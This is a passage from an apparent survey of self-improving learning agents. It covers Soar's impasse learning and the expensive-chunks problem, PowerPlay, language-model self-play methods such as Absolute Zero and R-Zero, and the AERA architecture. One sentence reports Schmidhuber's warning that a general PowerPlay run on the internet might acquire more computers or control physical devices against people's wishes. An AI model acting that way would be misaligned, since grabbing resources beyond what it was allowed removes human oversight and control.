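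The agent must generalize from the teacher's instructions, because the next button may be on a different table. For each instruction, it tries to explain from what it knows why the step helps, and it learns a general rule from the explanation. If it can't complete the explanation, it can wait for more information, guess the missing piece, ask another question or fall back on a weaker kind of learning. For instance, after hearing that pushing the button turns on the light, it asks whether the push causes the light to come on. It also asks why it must never grasp red blocks, and learns that they are explosive. These are knowledge-level gains, since the agent could not have worked out either fact.

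Huffman and Laird evaluate the agent mainly by the range of instruction it can use. It learned new tasks built from smaller ones, extended known tasks to new situations and learned facts about its surroundings. At any point in a lesson, the teacher can give a command whether or not the agent already knows it, so the teacher can divide a task in many ways. A procedure with six basic actions can be taught with more than 100 sequences of instructions, and one with seven can be taught with more than 400. The agent also accepts instructions for situations that have not arisen, such as the light being off. People often teach this way. In a record of someone learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of 508 instructions concerned hypothetical situations.

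Some earlier systems asked a teacher to approve every step of their reasoning. Instructo-Soar asks for help only at an impasse, so it needs less as it learns. But this means the teacher cannot interrupt, and some gaps in the agent's knowledge go undetected. Huffman and Laird note that the agent reaches no impasse when its actions are correct but inefficient. It can therefore keep using a slow method indefinitely, much as the traveller in Li and colleagues' network kept to the more expensive path.

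Explaining an instruction also requires enough background knowledge. Mohan and Klenk (2022), in *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition*, call it a crucial unanswered question how general knowledge of the world gets into Soar's semantic memory. Their agent, AILEEN, works with simple objects on a simulated table and uses impasses to find opportunities to learn. It asks a trainer for examples and generalizes from what the examples have in common, so it can learn even when its background knowledge is incomplete. The design assumes that the trainer is cooperative and always right.

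*CogRec* (2025) replaces the human teacher with a language model. When this Soar-based recommendation agent reaches an impasse, it pauses its own reasoning, sends the model a description of the problem and uses chunking to turn the advice into a permanent rule. Needing a person at every gap limited how fast BioAgent could learn, and CogRec removes that need. However, a wrong answer could do lasting harm, because the new rule prevents the impasse that would have led the agent to ask again. The mistake would go unnoticed unless something else exposed it.

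### When learned rules cost more than they save

Before each decision Soar has to find out which of its rules apply, and every new rule is one more to check. If checking takes longer than the search that the rule replaces, learning makes the agent slower. Researchers call this the utility problem, and Steven Minton's work in the 1980s made it widely known. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured it in Soar on eight small tasks. They separated the number of actions *n* that Soar's rules carried out from the time *t* that Soar spent on matching for each action. With 0 for before learning and 1 for after,

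$$\text{speedup} = \frac{n_0 t_0}{n_1 t_1} = \frac{n_0}{n_1} \times \frac{t_0}{t_1}.$$

| Task | Rules learned | Number of actions | Time per action | Total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times fewer | 1.1 times longer | 10.3 times shorter |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times fewer | 1.8 times longer | 5.2 times shorter |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times fewer | 1.2 times longer | 5.2 times shorter |
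| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times fewer | 2.2 times longer | 5.0 times shorter |
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times fewer | 6.7 times longer | about the same |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times fewer | 17 times longer | 1.2 times longer |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2 times fewer | 17 times longer | 3.1 times longer |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 25 times longer | 4 times longer |

In every task, Soar needed far fewer actions after learning. But in the magic-square task it took four times as long after learning only five rules, so the slowdown came from the time needed to process particular rules, not from the number of rules. Tambe and colleagues found such slow rules in only these four tasks, out of several dozen in the project's history.

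The grid task shows why matching a learned rule can take so long. Soar has to travel between two points four steps apart on a grid where each point has four neighbours. Before learning, the matcher considers four possible connections at each step. Soar then learns a rule that, in effect, prefers the first step of any four-step path to the goal. To apply it, the matcher looks for every such path. It builds 4 partial matches for the first step, 16 for the second, 64 for the third and 256 for the fourth, or 340 in all. Those 256 paths lead to only 25 points, and Soar needs just one path to one of them. In general, the work can grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a rule, so faster or more parallel hardware only delays the problem.

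To fix this, Tambe and colleagues restricted how a programmer may describe a task. Each point on the grid gets four attributes, "up", "down", "left" and "right", with one value each, instead of one attribute, "connected", with four values. The learned rule then describes a particular path, such as up, right, up, right, so the matcher builds only four partial matches. Because the rule is less general, covering the same 25 destinations takes 25 rules. Together they need 100 partial matches, still well below 340.

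This worked in all four slow tasks. For the magic square, learning had raised Soar's total running time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. With the restricted description, learning cut it from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds, again with five rules. In the Eight Puzzle, learning had raised the time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds and now cut it from 26.7 to 8.9, but Soar needed 86 rules instead of 11. The researchers chose the extra training problems by hand to fill in the missing rules, so the times after learning leave out much of the work needed to learn those rules. Having many rules also slows Soar down, even when each takes little time to match. In the grid task, each action took about twice as long after Soar had learned 142 such rules.

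Other remedies suited Soar less well. Minton and others had systems estimate whether each rule would save more time than it took, and discard those that would not. Soar cannot inspect its own rules, so it would have needed another fixed mechanism to judge them. Tambe and colleagues objected that no such mechanism could foresee every situation. Tambe's group also tried checking each rule's conditions in the best possible order. This cut the slowdown by a factor of two to three, but finding the order could take an hour for a single rule. Laird says the current version can forget learned rules that it rarely uses. That keeps the collection smaller, but it would not remove a rule that fires often and takes too long each time.

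### Whether each lesson speeds up the next

Soar is more plausibly recursive than BioAgent. The rules it learns guide its search in later substates, and that search produces new rules. In the Eight Puzzle, rules learned while placing one tile shortened the search for how to place others. By Han and colleagues' test, Soar revises part of its own improver because it uses these rules to learn as well as to act, although chunking itself never changes.

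The table shows why that does not guarantee faster learning. On magic squares, Soar came to need less than a sixth as many actions but took four times as long. Any claim that each lesson speeds up the next has to include the time spent finding and applying all the earlier lessons. The same holds for language-model agents that learn from failed tasks and keep libraries of skills, since they must find the right skill before they can use it.

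Soar's opportunities to learn are also limited, because it learns only at impasses and each successful chunk removes one. Once Soar has its 61 rules for the Eight Puzzle, it solves the puzzle without getting stuck and learns nothing more from it, like the halving learner after its last mistake. Before chunking became part of Soar, Newell and Rosenbloom had used it to model human practice. The time a person takes to do a task falls as a power of the number of repetitions, so each repetition saves less time than the one before. For its learning to keep accelerating, the agent would need new kinds of problems and new facts, which it can't get by reasoning about old problems.

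### Impasses in current language agents

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with recent agents built on language models, including 42 systems chosen for particular mechanisms. Many of the recent systems recover from failures, store skills or ask for help when they are uncertain. PALADIN, for instance, handles a problem similar to Soar's when something goes wrong, but is organized differently internally.

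Fan and Lan found no system with Soar's full combination, in which the agent identifies the kind of impasse, works on it in a separate substate and compiles the solution into something that prevents the impasse from recurring. *CogRec*, which is not among the systems they list, comes close by placing a language model inside Soar. Their finding is provisional because they coded the systems themselves and nobody had yet repeated the coding independently. They do not claim that the combination would improve language agents, but propose experiments to test whether it would. The history of expensive chunks suggests that such experiments should measure total running time as well as the number of steps saved.

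## PowerPlay, which looks for problems it cannot yet solve

Soar needs someone to give it new problems once it has mastered the old ones, but an agent could make up its own. *PowerPlay* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that keeps inventing tasks it cannot do and then learning to do them. Schmidhuber took the idea from infants, who try small experiments with their eyes and fingers and get bored with each one once they know the result. He hoped that the skills a machine learned in play would later help it solve problems set by people, as such skills seem to help children.

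A person could supply the tasks instead, but Schmidhuber argues in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) that human teachers generally don't know which tasks a system cannot yet do but could easily learn. A system that invents its own tasks also doesn't have to wait for its users to bring it new gaps.

### One round of the search

PowerPlay consists of a solver (a program or neural network that performs tasks) and a search procedure that changes it. Each task has a label that the solver can read and a test of whether the solver succeeded. The test can include a limit on running time or program size, so doing an old task faster can count as a new task.

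In Variant I, the basic version, the search generates candidate programs and gives each one a limited time to do three jobs:

1. Task invention: the candidate writes down a new task.
2. Solver modification: it makes a changed copy of the current solver. A few altered bits may be enough.
3. Correctness demonstration: it shows that the current solver fails the new task, and that the changed solver can do both the new task and every earlier one.

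If *sᵢ₋₁* is the current solver and *T₁* to *Tᵢ₋₁* are the earlier tasks, the search accepts a new task *Tᵢ* and a new solver *sᵢ* when

$$s_{i-1} \text{ fails } T_i \quad\text{and}\quad s_i \text{ solves } T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_i .$$

When PowerPlay finds the first candidate that meets these conditions, it adds the task to its list, replaces the solver and starts again. It detects the gap by testing its own solver, without outside feedback. Every accepted task comes with a solution, so PowerPlay never records a gap that it cannot fill.

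Schmidhuber argues that searching for a task and a solver together can be much quicker than searching for a solver alone, since the system can choose a simple task with an easy solution.

### A run of four tasks

Suppose the solver reads two digits, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. At the start it answers no to everything. One possible run is:

| Round | New task | The new solver answers yes when | Earlier tasks to retest |
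|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer yes to 00 | always | 0 |
| 2 | Answer no to 01 | the second digit is 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Answer yes to 11 | the second digit is 0 or, failing that, the first digit is 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Answer yes to 11 after one comparison | the two digits are equal | 3 |

In round 2, the search might first try the task "answer yes to 01". The solver already answers yes to everything, so this task reveals no gap. The search might then try "answer no to 01" with a solver that always answers no. This solver does the new task but fails the one from round 1, so the search rejects it too. A solver that checks the second digit can do both tasks. In round 4, the search sets an old task with a tighter limit. The solver from round 3 needs two comparisons to answer 11, and the new one needs only one.

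The guarantee against forgetting covers only the tasks on PowerPlay's list. The solver from round 3 answered yes to 10, but the solver from round 4 answers no, which PowerPlay allows because no task on the list mentions 10. "Answer yes to 10" could then become the fifth task, although an earlier solver could already do it. A solver that answers yes whenever the first digit is at least as large as the second would pass all five tests. Every possible input would then have a recorded answer, leaving no new answers to add. The recorded answer to 00 is yes only because the search found that answer first, and nothing outside the run makes it correct.

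### Why cheap tasks come first

One of Schmidhuber's implementations divides the search time by program length. A candidate of *L* bits gets 2^−L of the total time limit, and the limit doubles when no candidate succeeds within its share. A 3-bit candidate that needs 500 steps can finish once the limit reaches 4,096 steps, since an eighth of that is 512. A 10-bit candidate that needs only 10 steps cannot finish until the limit reaches 16,384. The search therefore finds the 3-bit candidate first, although it takes 50 times as many steps to run.

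Those steps include all three jobs, so a task takes few steps if the system can describe it briefly, learn it easily and check it quickly. The checking may take the most time. Each new skill in PowerPlay adds to the checking, much as each new rule in Soar adds to the matching. If every task takes one test and any change to the solver could affect any old skill, the hundredth task requires 99 retests, and the first hundred tasks require 4,950 in total. Candidates that fail partway through their retests add to that number.

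Schmidhuber suggests three ways to reduce the computation needed to check that old skills still work. The system could prove that a change leaves them intact, without running them. It could record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that depend on a changed part. Or it could freeze all the parts in use and let new skills only add to them. Freezing makes retesting almost unnecessary in some designs, but it could also let PowerPlay spend a long time inventing trivial tasks and solving each with a previously unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber expects that the system would have to start reusing old parts when it runs out of storage, if not sooner.

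### Using the solver to search for its own tasks

In Variant I the solver improves but the search procedure doesn't have to, so PowerPlay can accumulate skills without recursion. Schmidhuber also describes a self-referential version, in which the search gives the solver a formal description of the current round's goal and treats it as a task from outside. That goal is to find a new task and a changed solver that meet the conditions. The solver then proposes a pair. If it can prove theorems, it might also prove that the pair is valid. Otherwise the search can use the proposal to narrow down where it looks.

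A solver that improves at this task makes later rounds more productive, so its gains feed back into the improver. That would reach Han and colleagues' level L2, and comparing it with the original search could establish L3. But later experiments used simpler search methods, so the self-referential version is still a proposal.

PowerPlay's designers still fix which tasks, solvers and candidate programs are possible, how the search divides its time, and the conditions for accepting a pair. A bad proposal wastes time, but it cannot replace the solver unless the check is faulty. Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine has fewer fixed parts. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He considered such designs impractical for most real problems because of their large constant computational overhead.

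### The first experiments

In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tested two small systems. In the first, a neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. The system invented each task by picking a point and requiring the network to reverse its label for that point. It spent about half its search time simplifying the network. Early on, a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary grew more crooked as the network had to fit more points.

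In the second experiment, a network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of the Swiss city of Lugano. Each task had a label made up of numbers. After reading the label, the network had to move the window, stop by itself and finish in a particular internal state. The system set this target by recording the state in which the network first managed to stop.

In eight hours on an ordinary PC, this system learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, or about one every seven minutes, and the other 273 simplified the network or reduced the work that old skills required. A typical skill used about 600 of the network's 1,120 connections. The search tried changing between 1 and 15 connections at a time, but a successful new skill needed only 2.9 changes on average. Small changes affect fewer old skills, so less time is spent retesting them. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the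 search time for a new skill does not have to grow in proportion to the number of old ones.

New skills may have become rarer during the same run. They made up 50 of the first 227 tasks, or 22%, and 17 of the remaining 113, or 15%. These counts are too small to establish a trend, but Schmidhuber wrote that he expected it to become more and more difficult for the system to invent new tasks without forgetting old solutions.

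He listed other drawbacks. PowerPlay always takes the easiest next task, so a long series of easy tasks could keep it from learning a harder, more valuable one. Reaching the same goal counts as a different task if the environment changes, even through random noise, so a noisy sensor could supply new tasks that teach nothing of interest. Srivastava and colleagues, however, expect the system to eventually find one compact solution for all the noisy versions.

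Schmidhuber also warned against running a general version on the internet, where it might acquire more computers or control physical devices. Its behaviour would be hard to predict, and its only aim, solving more problems, could conflict with what people want.

### Language models that write their own exercises

In 2025, researchers began to train language models in a similar way. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to propose programming exercises and to solve them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program twice to confirm that it works and gives the same result both times, and also checks the solver's answers. Training then adjusts the model's weights to improve both its proposing and its solving.

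*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct because R-Zero has no interpreter to check answers.

PowerPlay requires a task that the old solver fails. A language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so both methods reward the question writer according to how often the solver succeeds:

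$$R_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1-p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad R_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

In Absolute Zero, *p* is the share of attempts that pass the interpreter's check, while in R-Zero it is the share that match the most common answer.

| *p* | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
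| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero gives the highest reward to questions of middling difficulty, and subtracts a penalty when many questions in a batch have similar wording. Zhao and colleagues also say they want moderate difficulty, but their formula rewards exercises most when the solver only occasionally gets them right.

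Both methods improved scores on tests written by people. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a coding model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters, 10.2 for seven billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. R-Zero raised the score of a model with four billion parameters by about 6.5 points on seven mathematics tests. The "zero" in both names refers to the exercises, as the models had already learned from large amounts of human text.

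Training also changes the part that writes the exercises, which belongs to the improver, so these systems are closer to recursion than PowerPlay's first experiments were. To test how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model only to solve exercises, while it continued to propose them. Its overall score rose by 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 when they trained both abilities. The difference was larger in *R-Zero*. According to its project page, the four-billion-parameter model scored 44.4 in mathematics after training on questions from an untrained Challenger, and 48.1 after one round with a trained Challenger. These comparisons resemble the one L3 requires and suggest that a better question writer produces larger gains. For the gains to compound, later rounds would also have to add at least as much as earlier ones.

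### How long the gains last

The project page gives R-Zero's average mathematics scores after each round:

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's improvement and 76% of the larger one's. When Huang and colleagues continued training, every model's scores eventually fell. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after one round, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving for three rounds.

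The Solver's majority answers were already becoming less accurate during the rounds that brought gains. The news site VentureBeat reports that they were right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, as judged by a much stronger model. By then, more than a third of the questions were training the Solver towards a wrong answer. This is hard to avoid because R-Zero rewards the Challenger most for questions that divide the Solver's attempts, and a divided vote is an unreliable way to find the right answer. Absolute Zero avoids the problem because Python can work out the answer even when the model usually gets it wrong.

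Majority voting can still improve the Solver. If the right answer is the most common one but appears in only five attempts out of ten, training can make it appear in nine. As with Soar's chunking, the learner becomes more reliable at using what it already has, but gains no new facts. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has used up the information it can learn from such a loop, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy its own outputs. A system can instead get new information from outside, as in *Dr. Zero* (2026), where a model writes and answers questions that require an external search tool.

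Many of R-Zero's questions are also faulty. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol examine 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The others had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or similar faults. R-Zero keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the Solver's ten attempts agree, and Huang and colleagues expected this filter to remove many faulty questions. In round five it instead raised the share of faulty questions, and only 27.6% of those it kept were valid. An impossible question can divide the Solver's answers just as a hard one does, so the filter can keep a question that is faulty rather than one that exposes a gap in the Solver's ability.

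To find out whether this causes the decline, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the other. The model's average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 46.5 with the invalid questions and to 49.9 with the repaired ones, so the faults prevented nearly all the improvement seen with the repaired set.

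The questions also became repetitive. In a sample from R-Zero's fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. R-Zero's penalty for repetition is based only on wording, and it had divided the most common type into 22 supposedly different groups. *R-Diverse* calls this failure a "Diversity Illusion", and adds that R-Zero checks for variety only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old patterns in later rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) found that R-Zero's questions became harder mainly because they became longer, without requiring deeper reasoning. Its method, R-Few, adds a small amount of human data, which kept the length and variety of questions steady.

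Later methods run for longer without collapsing. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports improvement over more than 250 training steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero's Solver. R-Quest, by Li, Huang and colleagues, first teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. The question writer then loses reward when most of the Solver's attempts reject a question. An unchanging copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the reward is removed if any of them is the same type. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch has a 43% chance of passing (0.9⁸), and one whose type makes up 30% has a 6% chance.

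After ten rounds, R-Quest's mathematics score was 5.75 points above the starting model's, while R-Zero's had fallen to 11.57 points below it. Better checking prevented this collapse, but R-Quest's progress still levelled off. It had already gained 5.47 points by its best round among the first five, so the later rounds added only about 0.3. The ten-round run used only a four-billion-parameter model. Larger models did better in both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, so a frontier model might keep gaining for longer.

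### Whether invented tasks are worth learning

An agent that looks for new problems can keep finding ones that nobody needs solved. PowerPlay's 67 window movements were all new to the network but had no use outside the experiment. Srivastava and colleagues gave the system no outside tasks, so they did not test their hypothesis that a system which had played for a while would learn such tasks faster. Schmidhuber concedes that people can design tasks for which self-taught skills don't help, or even slow the search. He replies mainly that curiosity plainly benefits people and animals in the real world, and that researchers should work out when it also benefits machines.

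The language-model results give this reply some support. Absolute Zero practised only on programs but improved most in mathematics. R-Zero practised on mathematics, and the four-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.9 to 27.6 on SuperGPQA, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. R-Quest's mathematics questions also raised the average score on two coding tests from 58.8 to 62.7.

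Self-made exercises had a large advantage over coding exercises chosen by experts when models started from the same coding model. Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics, while two models trained on the experts' exercises gained 3.6 and 4.6. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that models trained on such exercises gained only 0.65 points on average, but that comparison is less fair because most of those models started from a version that was already good at mathematics and had less room to improve.

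It is less clear that the exercises taught the models anything new. Zhao and colleagues also used their method to raise a general model's mathematics score from 27.5 to 38.4. But a version that the model's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 37.0 without self-made exercises. Much of the gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model had already acquired from human text.

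A language model trained on textbooks and code tends to invent tasks that resemble what people study, which makes those tasks more likely to be useful. The networks in PowerPlay's experiments start with random connections and have no such training, so the transfer seen in language models is poor evidence that the tasks PowerPlay invents would be useful.

Schmidhuber suggested steering PowerPlay by regularly adding tasks from outside, which would also influence what it invented afterwards. R-Few similarly steers language models with a small amount of human data. People then need to provide only a few examples of what is worth learning, and the agent can find most of the gaps itself.

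## AERA, which learns when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly

PowerPlay could spend eight hours inventing tasks because it didn't have to respond to anything outside the computer. A machine that drives a car or holds a conversation has to learn while events carry on around it. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents a design for such machines, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, or AERA. An AERA agent constantly predicts what will happen next. It learns when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal that it had not predicted it would reach.

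### Never enough knowledge or time

Nivel and colleagues base AERA's design on the computer scientist Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. They assume that a real agent lacks the halving learner's complete list of possibilities and has limited time to think. Its surroundings can enter states that nobody foresaw, and it receives more observations than it has time to process. They expect AERA to do its best with what it has, but do not claim that its behaviour is optimal.

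AERA stores most of its knowledge as models, which are small programs that link a cause to an effect. For example, a model might link grabbing a cube to the cube moving with the hand. AERA can run a model in either direction. If it observes the cause, it predicts the effect and sets a deadline for the effect to appear. If the effect is a goal, it makes the cause its next sub-goal. The designers provide a "seed" containing a few top-level goals (called drives), basic commands such as moving a hand, and some initial models. AERA learns the rest, which can amount to thousands of models.

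All this work competes for computing time. Each job, such as applying one model to one observation, has a priority that depends on how urgent and how certain the observation is and how much the model matters to current goals. AERA delays low-priority jobs and may cancel them, so it can meet a gap in its knowledge and never learn from it.

### From a surprise to a new model

With every goal and every prediction, AERA starts a small program that collects observations until the deadline. If the goal succeeds or the prediction fails, and no model had predicted that outcome, AERA looks through the collected observations for a cause:

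1. It sets aside observations that have already triggered a model or that it has already grouped into a larger pattern.
2. It takes each remaining observation as a possible cause, on the rule of thumb that causes come before effects. If several observations overlap in time, it treats them as one combined cause.
3. It builds a model that links the possible cause to the outcome, and replaces particular values with variables so that the model can apply again.
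4. It tries to calculate the variables in the effect from those in the cause, using linear formulas such as "new position = old position + speed × time". If a value is missing, it looks further back for an earlier observation that could supply it.
5. It deletes any model that cannot say when its effect should appear, since it could never check such a model, and puts the others to use.

After a failed prediction, AERA adds a new model, which predicts that the old one will fail in similar circumstances. AERA keeps the old model but blocks it whenever the evidence that it will fail outweighs the evidence that it will succeed.

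One surprise can produce several rival models, and Nivel and colleagues describe the process as closer to guessing than to proving. AERA tests the guesses by using them. A monitoring program compares each prediction with what happens and updates the model's reliability. If a model has made *e* predictions and *e⁺* of them were correct, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{e^+}{e+1} = \frac{e^+}{e} \times \frac{e}{e+1}.$$

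The first factor is the model's success rate, and the second approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. A model that has succeeded in its only attempt scores 0.5. One that has succeeded in all nine of its attempts scores 0.9, about the same as one that has succeeded in 90 out of 100. New models therefore have little influence until they have succeeded several times.

When a model's reliability falls below a threshold, AERA puts it on probation. The model still makes predictions and AERA still scores them, but other models don't use them. AERA returns the model to normal use if its reliability recovers, and deletes it if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

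A model with a long record of success could keep a high reliability score after the world has changed and its predictions have begun to fail. If a model has been right 900 times out of 1,000, it would take 800 failures in a row to bring its reliability down to 0.5. AERA therefore decides whether to put a model on probation using a temporary score that assumes a fixed number of predictions, however many the model has made.

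### Which bus goes to the university

Nivel and colleagues illustrate the process with an agent that wants to take a bus to Reykjavik University. It begins with a model which predicts that any bus will get there, whatever its colour, line number and licence plate. The agent then observes four trips:

| Trip | Colour | Line | Plate | Reaches the university? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | 19 | SX445 | Yes |
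| 2 | Yellow | 19 | KH203 | Yes |
| 3 | Yellow | 14 | PK238 | No |
| 4 | Yellow | 15 | UH714 | No |

After the first trip, the agent records the exact bus as a condition under which the model works. The second bus differs only in its plate, so the agent adds a more general condition, "yellow, line 19, any plate". This condition fits both successes, so its reliability is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

The agent uses the two failures to learn conditions that predict failure. It first records that the line 14 bus with plate PK238 goes elsewhere. The fourth bus differs from it in both line and plate, so the agent generalizes the condition to "yellow, any line, any plate". This fits two of the four trips, so its reliability is 2/(4 + 1), or 2/5. The reliability of the line 19 condition drops to the same value, because the calculation now counts all four trips, including two on other lines.

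The scores no longer separate the two conditions, although the condition for failure is too broad and also covers line 19. AERA therefore adds a model that blocks the condition for failure when a yellow line 19 bus arrives. If later trips confirm that plates are irrelevant, AERA will eventually delete the conditions that mention particular plates.

An unexpected success can then simplify what the agent knows. Since plates don't matter, the agent stops looking for them. But its original model still requires a plate, so the model cannot run and makes no prediction. When the agent reaches the university anyway, AERA builds a new model that uses only the colour and the line. This model covers what previously took four models, and it needs two values instead of three. The change adds nothing to what the agent knows about buses but leaves it more time for other jobs.

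### Where the learning effort goes

AERA has too little time to investigate every surprise. It keeps a success rate for each class of goals and predictions, and Nivel and colleagues make the priority of building new models proportional to how fast that rate is changing. This suggests an agent that studies whatever it is making progress on, but their formulas work differently for goals and predictions. Both start from the difference

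$$\Delta = \text{current success rate} - \text{best earlier success rate},$$

and ignore differences below a threshold. For goals, effort grows with Δ, so AERA studies goals that have begun to succeed more often than ever before without its knowing why. For predictions, effort grows with −Δ, so AERA studies the areas where its predictions have got worse.

Suppose 90 of an agent's first 100 predictions about buses are correct, but then the timetable changes and the next 20 are all wrong. The success rate falls from 90% to 75%, and this 15-point drop raises the priority of finding out why. If another class of predictions has been right 30% of the time from the beginning, its success rate hasn't dropped, so AERA makes no effort to improve it. This is sensible if the failures are random, but AERA misses a chance to improve if one good lesson would explain them.

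Early luck can also distort the formula's result. If an agent guesses its first coin toss correctly, its best earlier success rate is 100%. The rate later settles near 50%, which looks like a lasting decline, so AERA would keep looking for a cause that does not exist.

The priority of building a model from a surprise also falls linearly to zero over a period that the designers set, so an agent that stays busy for too long doesn't learn from the surprise.

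### What AERA can change in itself

| Part | Can AERA change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models and the patterns they use | Yes, it constantly adds and deletes them | Designers cannot write in advance all the knowledge that a complex environment requires |
| Priorities of jobs | Yes, it recalculates them as goals and evidence change | Time is short, so the most valuable jobs should come first |
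| Thresholds for using and deleting models | Yes, models can issue commands that adjust them | An overloaded agent can reduce its own work |
| Top-level drives | No, although it may lower the priority of some | An agent that rewrote its motives might break its designers' constraints |
| The executive, which runs the models and contains the algorithms for building and monitoring them | No | A fixed architecture avoids the search for provably good rewrites of the whole system |

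The last reason refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which nobody had built by 2013. Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA does not need the Gödel machine's proofs because each change is so small. Adding a model is safe because it starts with a low reliability and hardly affects the agent's behaviour, and so is deleting one that has already performed badly. This process keeps the best of the available models, which may be far from the best possible.

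The argument depends on the environment giving fair evidence, and they concede that the changes would be useless in a deceptive or hostile one. It also assumes that mistakes do little harm. BioAgent tests a new skill before adding it to the library, whereas AERA discovers that a model is bad when the model's predictions fail in use. AERA does simulate the consequences of a sub-goal before committing to it, but the simulation relies on the same models.

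### Learning to give an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA with an agent called S1, which learned to take part in conversations by watching them. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Situated Communication* (2014) describes the setting as a mock television interview. Two of the system's developers saw each other on screen as animated figures, with a desk full of objects between them. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, and software converted their speech into timestamped words. S1 received all this in real time and had to learn both roles well enough to replace either person. Its top-level goals included pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or another question.

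In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres by pointing and giving instructions such as "put it there". In the second, they discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper. The second conversation used a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 received no grammar.

| | Moving blocks | Discussing recycling |
|---|---|---|
| Time S1 spent observing | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
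| Turns in the conversation | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

S1 learned when to speak, when to point, how to order words and what "it" referred to. It also learned that it could get a block moved by asking someone else to move it. One result suggests that S1 did more than imitate. It had seen the interviewer interrupt as an interview approached its time limit. When S1 took over as interviewer, the person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

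S1's record of no errors is less impressive than it looks because the researchers let it observe until it could predict every major type of event before they tested it. They tested it with one of the people it had watched, for tens of minutes in each role, and checked videos of the sessions for errors. A statistical analysis of timing found similar patterns of question and answer with and without S1, though the patterns between the two people were somewhat more complex. The researchers expected S1's skills to carry over to other people because the developers had not followed a script, but they reported no tests with strangers or comparisons with other learning systems.

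The experiments also show that the pace of experience can limit how fast a system learns. The second task took S1 20 hours to learn, 480 times as long as the first, which Nivel and colleagues attribute to the far greater number of possible sentences. S1 learned from live conversation, so a faster computer would not have shortened that time. Replaying recordings at higher speed might have, as might pooling the models of several copies that had each watched a different conversation, but Nivel and colleagues tried neither.

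Nivel and colleagues list several limits of their own:

- **Hidden causes.** AERA looks for causes only among its observations. If roadworks out of sight divert the line 19 bus, AERA notices the failed prediction but may blame something irrelevant that it saw beforehand.
- **Other relations.** It also has difficulty discovering that two things are similar or equivalent.
- **No curiosity.** It cannot design an experiment to fill a gap. The researchers had tried giving a prototype goals that made it move at random and learn from the results, but they had to write and insert those goals by hand, so they left them out of S1.
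- **Scale.** They considered the work too recent to show whether the approach would scale.

### Growing an agent through experience

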